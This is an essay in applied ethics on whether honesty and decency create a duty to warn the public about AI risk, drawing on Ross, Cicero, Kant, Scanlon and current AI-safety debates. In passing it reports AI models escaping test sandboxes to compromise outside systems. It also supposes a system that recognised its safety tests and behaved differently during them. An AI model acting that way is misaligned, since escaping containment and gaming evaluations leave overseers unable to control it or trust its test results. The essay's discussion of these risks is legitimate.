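# The ethical grounds for informing the public about AI risk

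## The question and the ideas it needs

The ethics of informing the public about AI risk is a topic in applied moral philosophy. Suppose someone reasonably believes that artificial intelligence may gravely harm people who do not know of the danger. Must she tell them, even if nobody has asked? If so, does the duty come from honesty and decency, or from the good that telling them would do?

People who issue warnings about AI have given both kinds of reason. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on human extinction in May 2023. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the release by saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. This reason includes no claim about benefits. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement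 Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks instead argued from results, saying that it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions so that AI risks "don't catch us off guard". The two reasons lead to the same advice as long as telling people does good, but to different advice when it changes nothing or when the speaker could have done more good by spending the time on something else.

### What AI risk means

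AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI systems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, traced catastrophic risk to four sources: people who use AI to do harm on purpose, competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build them, and systems that escape human control. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the chance that humanity dies out. AI also causes less extreme harms already, among which Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. A duty to inform the public could apply to any of these, but the debate about that duty mostly concerns catastrophic risk.

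The usual historical reference point is the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which carries the text, explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was kept to one sentence to make this easier.

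In October 2026, CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that around 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They also asked for a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. Their letter came after AI models escaped poorly sealed test environments and compromised outside systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Experts still disagree widely about the size of the risk.

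What the public does not know about AI risk is less obvious than it seems. The 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, so the basic idea was already widely known. But people can hear the idea and dismiss it as science fiction or marketing. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, told Vincent he was shocked that the public didn't know how little the field understands its own systems. On that account, the public is missing a fact about the experts. People who know the idea from films may still not know that people who build AI for a living are afraid of it.

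### Kinds of duty

The most useful idea for this subject comes from *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of the British philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 book *The Right and the Good*. Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident or help its victims by breaking the promise. He should break it. In Ross's view, he has two duties at that moment, and the duty to help outweighs the duty to keep his promise. The promise keeps its force, so he still owes his friend some amends afterwards. Ross differs here from philosophers who think that only results matter, who would say that the promise counted only for the good it would have done.

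Ross called a duty of this sort a "prima facie duty". An act is a prima facie duty because of the kind of act it is, such as keeping a promise, and it would be the agent's actual duty if no other moral consideration stood against it. Many philosophers now prefer the term *pro tanto* duty, from the Latin for "to that extent", because "prima facie" wrongly suggests that it only looks like a duty at first glance. A pro tanto duty has real weight, though other considerations can outweigh it.

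Ross listed seven such duties, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023): fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. None always takes priority, and Ross offered no formula for weighing them. One studies the situation as fully as one can and forms a considered opinion, and he said the result "is never more" than that. The list does not name honesty or decency. Ross placed truthfulness under fidelity because he reasoned that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. Decency, the minimum concern anyone owes a stranger, seems to be a small and rather firm part of beneficence.

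Immanuel Kant also distinguished perfect from imperfect duties. A perfect duty requires a particular act, such as repaying a specific sum to a specific lender. An imperfect duty requires a person to pursue an end, such as relieving poverty, but leaves open when and how to do so, and how much to do.

The difference between perfect and imperfect duties matters for AI risk. Nobody can speak to eight billion people, so nobody has a perfect duty to tell each of them. Someone could still have a narrower perfect duty, such as answering truthfully when a neighbour asks. A researcher with only an imperfect duty must make informing people of the danger one of her aims, but she may choose whom to tell and when, and may spend most weeks on other things. Her silence at one dinner would not show that she had neglected this duty, though ten years of such silence might.

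How much latitude a duty allows over when and how to fulfil it is separate from how much weight it has against other duties. Ross's promise to meet his friend is a perfect duty because it specifies the person, place and hour, but the duty to respond to an accident still outweighs it. So even if something can outweigh the duty to inform, it doesn't follow that people may fulfil it whenever they please.

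### Informing, warning and persuading

A speaker informs people when she tells them something true in a form they can follow. She succeeds if they understand it, whatever they conclude from it. A warning also informs, but it adds the claim that the hearer, or someone the hearer cares about, is in danger, and that the danger deserves attention or precaution. Persuasion aims at agreement or action, so it fails if the hearer understands perfectly but remains unmoved.

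Real messages mix all of these. On 26 November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, posted an open letter to his family on the social network X. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he put the probability of AI destroying or disempowering humanity before the end of 2030 at about that of a coin toss, unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. This estimate is information in the sense that it reports what one specialist believes. His advice to keep two weeks of food and water at home, with some cash in case online banking stops working, is part of a warning. His request that readers raise the matter with their political representatives is persuasion. A reader might accept any one of the three and reject the others.

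The 2023 statement is an odd case by this measure. It makes a recommendation but gives no probability, date or mechanism, so readers mainly learn who was willing to sign it.

Honesty and decency support informing and warning people more readily than persuading them. A duty to inform people ends once they have been told, whereas a duty to persuade them would last as long as they disagreed and would tempt the speaker to use whatever wording worked best. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide for people who want to raise the subject with others, shows some of this tension. Much of its advice, such as avoiding hyperbole, listening first, admitting uncertainty and not treating the other person as a potential convert, would suit someone who only wanted to inform. It also advises speakers to offer some hope, because listeners who hear none are likely to end up hopeless. That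 is sensible for keeping a conversation going, but a speaker who wants only to inform also has to ask whether the evidence supports the hope.

### Two readings of "honesty and decency alone"

Someone who says that honesty and decency alone require us to tell the public about AI risk may be making either of two claims.

The *grounding claim* is that honesty and decency are enough to give a person who knows of a grave danger a pro tanto duty to tell those who face it. Nobody has to show first that telling them would produce the best results overall. The *settling claim* is much stronger: honesty and decency decide what she should do after she has counted everything else, including her other obligations, the other uses of her time and any harm that telling them might cause.

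An ordinary case shows how the grounding claim can be true while the settling claim is false. A woman in a supermarket car park notices that a stranger is about to drive off with an almost flat rear tyre. She ought to tell him, because it would take ten seconds and he could be badly hurt on the road. She needs no theory of the general good to see this, and we would think poorly of her if she shrugged and walked on. But her passenger has just started having a severe allergic reaction, and the hospital is five minutes away. She is right to drive off without stopping to warn him, though she should shout a warning through the window if she can. Decency gives her a real duty to the stranger, but that duty does not settle what she should do.

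The duty in the car park rests partly on results, since the point of speaking is to prevent a crash, and decency is concern for what may happen to someone. The grounding claim excludes only the idea that the woman owes the stranger a warning because speaking would add more to the welfare of the world than anything else she could do in those ten seconds. Her duty is to him, and she has it because he is in danger and she can easily help.

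Separating the claims shows that some arguments prove less than they seem to. Suppose a critic shows that an AI researcher would protect more people by continuing her research than by giving interviews. That counts against the settling claim but not the grounding claim, because she would still have a duty to inform the public, even though something else outweighed it. Similarly, a campaigner who proves that the duty exists has not yet shown that anyone should set aside other work to fulfill it.

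The settling claim can be general or local. The general version, that honesty and decency always outweigh opposing considerations, is hard to defend, and anyone who accepts Ross's account must reject it. The local version may well be true. In a particular case, the warning may be so easy to give, and the danger so grave, that no opposing consideration has comparable weight. This depends on facts that differ from speaker to speaker.

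### Three speakers

An executive at a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, knows more than almost anyone about what those systems do in testing, and can easily reach reporters. But the executive also helps to create the danger, which makes any warning awkward, and listeners have grounds to suspect the executive of either playing the danger down or playing it up. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" while they express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his posts and replies from people at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10 percent within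 the next decade. His reply supports Coxon on what insiders believe, but it is weaker evidence about how executives talk to reporters. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects instead that the industry floods public debate with potential future risks because doing so serves its interests.

The independent researcher, such as Jurkovic, has expertise but no part in building the product. Sakshi Post's *AI's Rapid Growth Raises Fears Over Jobs, Safety and Humanity's Future* reports that he had worried about AI for several years and now feels responsible for speaking openly. If he is right about that responsibility, this raises the question of when it began. He addressed the letter to his loved ones, to whom he presumably owes more than he owes strangers, and then published it where strangers would read it. Some of them received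 an altered version of his claims. He presented his figures as personal assessments and made the coin toss conditional on no slowdown, but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits the condition.

The lay person has become convinced of the danger by reading or listening to others. She has run no experiments and has no inside knowledge, so she can honestly tell people little more than that certain experts are worried and why she finds them credible. She speaks to her family, her colleagues and perhaps her member of parliament, and risks little beyond some awkwardness.

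The lay person is also the clearest test of the grounding claim. If the executive has a duty to inform, it may come from exposing other people to a risk, and the researcher's may come from her profession. The lay person has neither role, so if she has a duty to tell anyone, it most likely comes from honesty and decency.

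## Does honesty require telling people what they have not asked?

Someone who fears AI but tells people it is perfectly safe is lying. It is harder to say whether someone who fears AI and never mentions it is being dishonest. Philosophers have argued about this kind of silence for more than two thousand years, often using the example of a grain merchant from Cicero's book on moral duties, *De Officiis* (44 BC, translated by Walter Miller in 1913).

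Cicero describes an honest merchant who brings a large cargo of grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when grain sells there at enormous prices. On the voyage he saw several other merchants' ships, loaded with grain and bound for Rhodes. The Rhodians don't know this, and the price will fall when they find out. Should he tell them, or keep quiet and sell for as much as he can get? He would never keep the news from them if he thought that was wrong, but he is unsure whether it is.

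Most people who worry about AI and keep it to themselves have said nothing false, and nobody has asked them about it.

### From lying to not volunteering

The merchant would be lying if he said, "No other ships are coming." *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Edwin Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The merchant's statement would be a lie even if a storm had sunk the other ships without his knowledge, because he would still believe it to be false.

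He could also mislead the Rhodians by telling them something true. "I saw no other grain ships in your harbour when I came in" is accurate, but a worried buyer will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. In Mahon's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

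A milder course would be to mislead the buyers by silence. Suppose a buyer tells the merchant it's lucky he came, since there will clearly be no more grain before spring. The merchant hears this and says nothing. He has made no statement, so on the traditional definition he can't have lied. He may still have deceived the buyer, because deception doesn't require a statement. In *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, deception includes deliberately withholding information from someone who is thereby misled into a false conclusion, if the person withholding it wants that to happen.

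Finally, the merchant could do only what Cicero describes. Nobody mentions other ships and he doesn't bring them up, so he has only failed to volunteer the truth.

Honesty forbids lying, and few people would call the merchant honest if he relied on the remark about the harbour. Letting the buyer's mistake stand also looks dishonest, though it is harder to say exactly why. The main dispute is over the last case, and whether honesty requires the merchant to volunteer what he knows. If it does, honesty includes candour and might by itself give people a duty to speak about AI risk. Otherwise, that duty needs another source.

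### What Diogenes and Antipater disagreed about

Cicero gives the two sides of the argument to two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes holds that a seller must declare the defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. In his view, a merchant who brings his grain, offers it for sale, and charges no more than anyone else has wronged no one.

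Antipater answers that the merchant was born to serve human society and that his interests and the community's are the same, so he should not conceal from people the plentiful supplies that are about to reach them.

Diogenes objects to the word "conceal", because concealing something is different from not revealing it. He says he is not revealing the nature of the gods to Antipater either, though that knowledge would be worth far more than the news that wheat is getting cheaper. So he cannot have a duty to tell people everything that would be useful for them to hear.

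Antipater replies that he does have that duty, if he remembers the fellowship that nature has established among people. Diogenes says he remembers it well, and asks whether this fellowship leaves any room for private property. If it doesn't, the merchant should give his grain away rather than sell it.

As this last exchange shows, Antipater's argument is about what people owe one another, and it applies to bread as much as to news. If it obliges the merchant to tell the Rhodians about the fleet, it would also seem to oblige him to feed a family that cannot pay. Antipater may be right about both duties, but a merchant who turned the family away would be hard-hearted rather than dishonest, and if Antipater is right, so would a merchant who kept quiet about the fleet.

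Cicero sides with Antipater about what the merchant should do, but for a narrower reason. He agrees with Diogenes that merely keeping quiet is not concealment. In Cicero's view, a person conceals something when he knows it, others have an interest in knowing it, and he wants to keep them ignorant *for his own profit*. The merchant meets all three conditions. Cicero says such a man is not open or straightforward, and calls him shifty, sly and artful.

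Suppose a passenger on the merchant's ship has seen the same fleet and has nothing to sell. He walks through the market at Rhodes, watches people pay famine prices, and says nothing because he is tired and hungry. He conceals nothing by Cicero's definition, since he makes no money from anyone's ignorance, but he is at least as much at fault as the merchant by Antipater's principle, since he could so easily have spoken. Most of us would call the passenger selfish or lazy, but it would be strange to call him a liar or a cheat. The merchant's silence offends us in a way the passenger's doesn't, because the merchant profits from the Rhodians' ignorance. Cicero later states the general rule as a ban on taking advantage of a neighbour's ignorance.

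Cicero's companion example involves danger, so it is closer to AI risk. A man sells a house that is thought to be healthy. Only he knows that it is unsanitary, has vermin in every bedroom, and has such bad timbers that it may collapse. Diogenes thinks the buyer should use his own judgement, and asks what could be sillier than an auctioneer shouting that he has an unhealthy house for sale. Antipater points out that the Athenians publicly cursed anyone who refused to show a lost traveller the way. He says letting the buyer rush into the purchase is worse, because the seller is deliberately leading him astray.

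Antipater's view matched Roman law on this point. In a case Cicero describes, the augurs (priests who read omens in the sky) ordered Tiberius Claudius Centumalus to pull down the upper parts of his house because they blocked the view. Claudius promptly sold the house without mentioning the order. The judge, Marcus Cato, made him pay for the buyer's loss, ruling that good faith requires a seller to disclose any known defect. Cicero thought the grain merchant had also violated this principle, but he admitted that the law could not cover every silence of that kind.

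Thomas Aquinas, who knew Cicero's *De Officiis* well, agreed with it about the house but not about the grain. Goldin (2006) explains in *Ciceronian Business Ethics* that Aquinas thought selling a tottering house as a safe one in itself gives the buyer "an occasion of loss or danger." The merchant's grain is sound and worth its current price, which will fall only because other ships will arrive. Aquinas says it would be "exceedingly virtuous" of the merchant to tell the Rhodians about the ships, but that justice does not require it. Goldin suspects that most of us would still want him to tell them. But Goldin objects to Cicero's more general rule that duties to the wider community always come before duties to oneself and one's family. Under that rule, he says, a parent might have to teach the neighbourhood's children instead of helping her own with their homework.

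Under Aquinas's distinction, a company that sells an AI system with a hidden danger resembles the house seller, and a later section covers what it owes its customers and the public. A person who has merely learned of the danger is more like the passenger. Her news is worse than the passenger's, so she has a stronger reason to speak. But that reason comes from the harm people may suffer, and the size of the harm doesn't make her silence a deception.

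### Kant on keeping quiet

Immanuel Kant held that lying is never permissible, but he distinguished truthfulness from candour, as Mahon (2011) points out in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*. A truthful person believes what she says, while a candid person also says what she believes, including things she could have kept to herself. A reticent person keeps her thoughts to herself, but may be truthful whenever she does speak. Kant's ban on lying therefore does not imply an equally strict duty to tell others the truth, although *Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant* (2010) notes that many people have inferred that it does.

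Kant discussed reticence in his letters to Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had written to him for advice. *Kant and Maria Von Herbert* (2006) defends his distinction between reticence and lying against the philosopher Rae Langton. The paper argues that a lie always aims to deceive, but a reticent person may simply let someone remain ignorant, which deceives nobody and may be permissible.

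Even Kant's notorious example of the murderer at the door leaves room for silence in ordinary life. A would-be murderer asks a householder whether his intended victim is inside, and Kant says that the householder must not lie. Readers often wonder why the householder doesn't just refuse to answer. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) explains that the murderer threatens to kill him too unless he says yes or no, so Kant doesn't consider silence as a way out. People who would rather not discuss AI at a dinner party can usually decline to answer.

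However, "may be permissible" is an important qualification. The woman in the car park who sees a stranger about to drive away on a flat tyre would deceive nobody if she kept walking, but she would still do wrong. Kant's distinction shows only that her fault would not be untruthfulness.

### When silence deceives

So far, the only support for the claim that silence can deceive has been the example of the merchant who went on counting his money. In 1977, the American philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave a more systematic account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They distinguished four things that can happen to a person's beliefs and said that a deceiver may either cause or allow each one, which gives eight kinds of deception.

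| What happens to the other person | The deceiver causes it | The deceiver allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Tells a colleague that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, knowing that the board forced him out | Lets the colleague read this in a newspaper and says nothing |
| Keeps a false belief | Assures a doubting child that Santa Claus is real | Doesn't correct the child |
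| Loses a true belief | Distracts a forgetful person so that he forgets something for good | Doesn't stop him from getting distracted |
| Never gains a true belief | Hides the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake | Doesn't mention the earthquake |

Most people who keep quiet about AI risk leave others unaware of it. If Chisholm and Feehan are right to call this deception, a person who knows of the danger deceives everyone she doesn't tell. But by that standard she also deceives them about every distant earthquake, and about everything else she knows and they don't. Diogenes of Babylon similarly argued that he wasn't concealing the nature of the gods from someone just by not telling him about it.

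Mahon thinks that nothing in the bottom row has to be deception. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing it is Riga. Keeping someone from learning a truth may be a serious wrong, but nobody has deceived him unless he believes something false. This seems right, and it means that a bystander who stays silent deceives no one unless her silence has caused or sustained a false belief.

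Staying silent does not deceive someone merely because they hold a false belief. Suppose a man on a train hears two strangers behind him agree that no serious scientist worries about AI. He knows they are wrong but says nothing. He has left their mistake uncorrected, but he hasn't deceived them, because their belief does not depend on him and would be the same if he were asleep.

Silence deceives when someone reasonably takes it to mean something false, and the silent person knows this and does not correct it. The buyer at Rhodes told a merchant who had just come from Alexandria that no more grain was coming, and he could fairly expect the merchant to correct him if he was wrong. The strangers on the train, however, were not relying on the man in front to tell them anything.

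According to the British philosopher Paul Grice, people in conversation normally assume that each speaker will say what he believes and will say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires. Listeners therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, uses these two rules to explain how people deceive each other by not saying things. He concludes that half-truths and deceptive omissions can mislead people as badly as outright lies. He even allows that silence may be a lie where others can interpret it as communication.

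A direct question creates this sort of expectation most clearly. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror did not speak or raise his hand when the court questioned the panel. The court treated his silence as a negative answer, and therefore as perjury. A partial answer to an informal question can mislead in the same way. If a researcher's brother asks what worries her about AI and she mentions only cheating in schools, he will assume that she has told him her main worry.

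An earlier statement can also make silence deceptive. A doctor sincerely tells a patient that his scan is clear, then looks again a week later and finds a shadow. She has not lied, but the patient still believes the scan is clear because she told him so. If she keeps quiet, she is deliberately leaving him with a false belief that she is responsible for. The same holds for anyone who has told people that AI is nothing to worry about and has since changed their mind.

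Some people also have roles in which others rely on them to speak up. AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, gives the examples of lawyers and agents, whose clients expect them to disclose anything relevant. Enemies in war don't expect this of each other. Swimmers can reasonably take a lifeguard's silence, but not a sunbather's, as a sign that the water is safe.

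An experiment on ordinary usage supports this, up to a point. For *Lying by Omission* (Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues, 2021), about a hundred American adults read about Mary and Bob, who own a painting supplies shop. Mary asks Bob to tell her when they are running short of lime-green paint. Bob doesn't want to buy any more, so when the paint runs low he doesn't tell her. In one version, Bob had explicitly agreed to keep Mary informed, and 85 percent of readers said that he had lied to her. In another, he had explicitly refused, and only 41 percent said so. The researchers warn that readers of the first version may instead have meant that Bob lied when he agreed. But on either explanation his agreement made the difference, since he kept the same fact from Mary in both versions.

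Bob's refusal also shows how a person can stay honest without reporting anything. If he has said he won't keep track of the paint, Mary can't reasonably take his silence to mean there is plenty. Similarly, someone who says "I'd rather not talk about what I've seen at work" has told her listeners not to draw conclusions from what she leaves out. They may guess that the news is bad, but she has not misled them. A person who no longer wants to report on dangers can give up that role, if she does so openly.

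Silence also cannot deceive a person who already knows what is left unsaid. Cicero reports a lawsuit over a house that Marius Gratidianus sold back to its previous owner, Sergius Orata, without mentioning a legal burden on the property. Orata's lawyer insisted that Gratidianus should have declared it. Gratidianus's side answered that nobody had deceived Orata, who knew about the burden because he had sold Gratidianus the same house a few years before. Similarly, someone who has read the experts' warnings about AI is not deceived when a friend doesn't mention them.

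Honest people therefore usually have a choice. In each of these situations, they can tell the truth or openly decline to. Both are honest, but only telling the truth informs anybody. A duty to inform the public has to rule out openly declining, and the idea of not misleading people gives no grounds for ruling it out.

### Alfour's wider definition of lying

Some people who campaign about AI risk would reject this conclusion. In the post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accuse much of the AI safety community of lying to the public. Leahy is the former head of Conjecture whom Vincent interviewed, and Alfour has since defended and refined the argument.

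They aim it at people who privately want the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop, but who think a halt is politically impossible and that asking for one would make them look like extremists. These people tell no outright falsehoods, but they campaign for something milder, such as a responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises to add safeguards as its systems become more capable. If we substitute Alfour's later definition, the argument runs as follows.

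1. To lie is to communicate "anti-information", Alfour's word for information that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes.
2. People can do this by leaving things out as well as by saying things that are false.
3. Many people in AI safety believe that all progress towards AGI should stop, and that otherwise there is more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. They don't say so in public, and they advertise milder views.
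4. The public and politicians predictably conclude that the milder views are all that these people believe.
5. So these people are lying, whatever their intentions and however it feels to them.
6. Lying in public about grave matters is wrong, unless the liar has a far better reason than her own influence.
7. So these people should say publicly what they believe.

Leahy and Alfour support the fourth step from experience. They report often being told that they are a minority voice and that most of the AI safety community thinks there is an acceptable way to continue. They call the practice "lying for personal gain", because those who do it want influence and access. Their complaint resembles Cicero's, since his concealer also profits from what others don't know.

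One objection is that omissions aren't lies. A commenter on the post wrote that hiding one's beliefs can mislead, and is perhaps dishonest, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie, and that "mislead" would have been a better word.

The paint-shop experiments suggest that the commenter is right about the word "lie". When Chernak and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about whether Bob had lied, 58 percent said yes if he had only failed to mention that the paint was low, against 92 percent if he had told Mary that there was plenty. They suspected that some people said yes because they disapproved of Bob and had no other way to show it, so they gave a new group a list of descriptions and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 6 percent of this group said that the silent Bob had lied, while 83 percent said so of the Bob who told a falsehood. Almost everyone ticked that the silent Bob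 had withheld information, but only a quarter ticked that he had misled Mary. In a further experiment with 210 people, raising the stakes made no difference, which suggests that people don't start to call an omission a lie because more depends on it. These are small samples of Americans recruited online, and how people use a word doesn't settle what Bob ought to have done.

Alfour regards this as an empty dispute about terms. He points out that it is easy to fool people without saying anything technically false. He cares about whether a speaker predictably leaves her listeners more wrong, and he thinks that people who insist on the narrow definition are often excusing themselves.

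He has a good point about the advocates he has in mind. Someone who speaks regularly about AI policy, and whom journalists and officials consult for her honest opinion, misleads them if she lets them think a modest measure is all she would want. They rely on her, and she knows what they will infer, so she does wrong whether or not we call it lying.

But this conclusion follows from the ordinary account of when silence deceives, without the wide definition. That account also explains why some of the people whom Leahy and Alfour accuse may be innocent. As the same commenter said, someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. She would become dishonest if she pretended that $15 was her ideal. Likewise, a researcher can present a scaling policy she backs as something that might actually pass without misleading people, but she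 misleads them if she presents it as sufficient, or lets them think so when they ask.

The wide definition matters only when it covers people the ordinary account does not, so it should be tested on a private person. An accountant, for example, has read a lot about AI and is now frightened of it. She has never spoken or written about it, no one has asked her, and her colleagues, if they think about it at all, assume she has no opinion. Is she lying?

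If we read Alfour's definition strictly, she isn't lying. She has communicated nothing, and her colleagues are no more wrong about AI than they would be if she worked somewhere else. They wrongly think she has no opinion, but that is hardly a grave matter. On this reading, an omission counts as a lie only when it gives people a wrong idea, and Alfour's view is much like the ordinary one, except that he uses a harsher word and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

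One could stretch the definition of lying to include her by saying that she lies if her silence leaves people more wrong than they would have been had she spoken. She would then be lying about AI, but also about tax law, her neighbour's divorce and the plots of novels she has read, since she could have informed somebody about each of them. Everyone would be lying all the time under this definition, so the charge would no longer do much to distinguish the people Alfour most wants to criticise from anyone else.

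Alfour doesn't go that far. He thinks that lying to a murderer at the door can be justified, that bluffing in a game is harmless, and that people may even lie to protect their private lives. He wants extremely high standards only about extinction and the future of humanity. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it depends on the stakes rather than on honesty. The accountant is equally truthful whether she stays silent about AI or about the novels. If only the first silence is wrong, it is wrong because AI may kill people who could use the warning. Alfour then shares Antipater's premise that we owe useful truths to others because of what they may gain or lose by them.

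Leahy and Alfour say that people should be honest even when they think it increases the chances of doom, but their arguments for speaking out are mostly about effects. They say that lies have more unintended consequences than the liar expects, that junior people copy their leaders, and that anyone who states her fears publicly makes it easier for the next person to do so. Each of these may be a good reason to speak, because it suggests that speaking helps. But none of them gives a person who doubts that it will help a reason to think that honesty requires it.

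### When each speaker's silence misleads

Executives at AI companies mislead by silence more often than other speakers do, because reporters and legislators question them directly and they often make public statements. Suppose an executive announces in March that a new system has passed every safety test, then learns in June that the system had recognised the tests and behaved differently because of it. She didn't lie in March, but many people now believe something false because of what she said, and her silence leaves them relying on it. She also fits Cicero's definition of a concealer, since her company earns money while its customers remain ignorant. Company secrecy complicates her position, but she can still withdraw the statement and say that she isn't free to explain why.

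Jacob Coxon complains that insiders tone down their fears when they talk to the press. If he is right, they are misleading the public with what they say, which is worse than staying silent.

An independent researcher has usually promised the public less. If she studies how language models handle grammar, nobody takes her silence about extinction as a sign that all is well. But if her job is to test systems for danger and publish the results, people do take her silence that way, much as swimmers assume the water is safe when the lifeguard says nothing. A researcher with that job should not publish a reassuring result about a system and withhold an alarming one about the same system.

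Many leading scientists have now signed public warnings about AI, so someone who still thinks the experts are calm can't reasonably have got that idea from one researcher's silence. This weakens the case for giving every AI researcher a little of the lifeguard's responsibility, which rests on people's tendency to assume that scientists would speak up if there were a danger. That assumption was natural some years ago, and a field in which almost everyone kept quiet may well have misled the public as a group, though no single member did.

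Her family is different because they know what she does for a living and may well watch her for signs of worry. If her father asks over lunch whether he should be worried about AI and she tells him not to be silly, she has deceived him, however kindly she meant it. Saying that she would rather not talk about work today wouldn't deceive him, but it wouldn't tell him anything he could use either.

A lay person's silence about AI risk rarely misleads anyone, because she has no role that others rely on and nobody assumes AI is safe just because she hasn't mentioned it. If her sister asks what she thinks, honesty requires a truthful answer. It may also require her to tell her friends that she has changed her mind if she used to call the fear nonsense, since some of them may still believe that because of her. But if she has never spoken about AI and nobody asks, she can stay silent without being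 dishonest. Any duty to warn people would then rest on the danger they may be in and how easily she could tell them about it.

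## Does decency require warning strangers?

Suppose you are walking by a river at dusk and see that a flood has carried away the middle of a road bridge. A car comes round the bend. The driver is a stranger, he can't see the gap, and he has asked you nothing. If you shout and wave your arms, he will stop.

You should obviously shout. Honesty doesn't explain why, because you would deceive nobody by keeping quiet. You should shout because he is about to die and you can prevent it with almost no trouble. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

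1. The driver is in grave danger.
2. He doesn't know about it.
3. If you warned him, he could avoid it.
4. Warning him would cost you very little.
5. Anyone who can save a person from a grave and unsuspected danger by warning him, at very little cost, has a pro tanto duty to warn him.
6. So you have a pro tanto duty to warn the driver.

The first four premises describe what is happening on the road. The fifth is a moral principle that almost everyone accepts in the driver's case. But philosophers disagree about why it is true, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about people who are further away or harder to help.

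### Why you should shout

In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished a Good Samaritan, who goes to real trouble for a stranger, from a "minimally decent Samaritan", who does the least that anyone could do without disgrace. She used the example of Kitty Genovese, who was murdered in New York in 1964. Newspapers had reported, in what later proved to be an exaggeration, that thirty-eight neighbours saw or heard the attack and did nothing. Thomson thought that running out to help would have been splendid, because it meant risking death, but that minimal decency required at least reporting the danger by phoning the police. She also argued that we sometimes ought to help people who have no right to our help. On her view, someone who fails to warn a stranger of danger may be callous without violating the stranger's rights.

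Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. He reasoned that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The driver's death would be very bad and shouting would sacrifice nothing comparable, so you ought to shout. For Singer it doesn't matter who the driver is, or that you are the person on the bank. Anyone who accepts his principle must do far more than a minimally decent Samaritan, because she could always prevent something bad somewhere.

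In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon starts from what people can justify to one another. He thinks an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. You couldn't reasonably reject a rule that requires you to shout, since shouting takes so little effort and drivers have so much at stake. Scanlon accepts a general rule of this kind, the Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if you could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

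He adds a principle of helpfulness that covers people who are in no danger. Suppose I am talking to a woman and realise I know something that would save her a great deal of time and effort on a project central to her life. If I have no good reason to keep it to myself, it would be wrong to do so out of mere indifference. This duty of candour is limited because it arises towards a particular person whose needs I have just learned. It therefore avoids the difficulty that Diogenes raised for Antipater, who seemed to owe everyone every useful truth.

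Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) is a more recent attempt to explain such duties without a general theory of morality. As Sinclair explains in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which tend to make an act morally required, from permitting reasons, which tend to make it permissible to do something else. The driver's life gives you a requiring reason to shout. If an armed man were searching for you in the woods, the risk to your own life would give you a permitting reason to stay quiet, perhaps a strong enough one. You could still shout, and people would admire you for it. If nobody is searching for you, you don't have that permitting reason, so you must shout.

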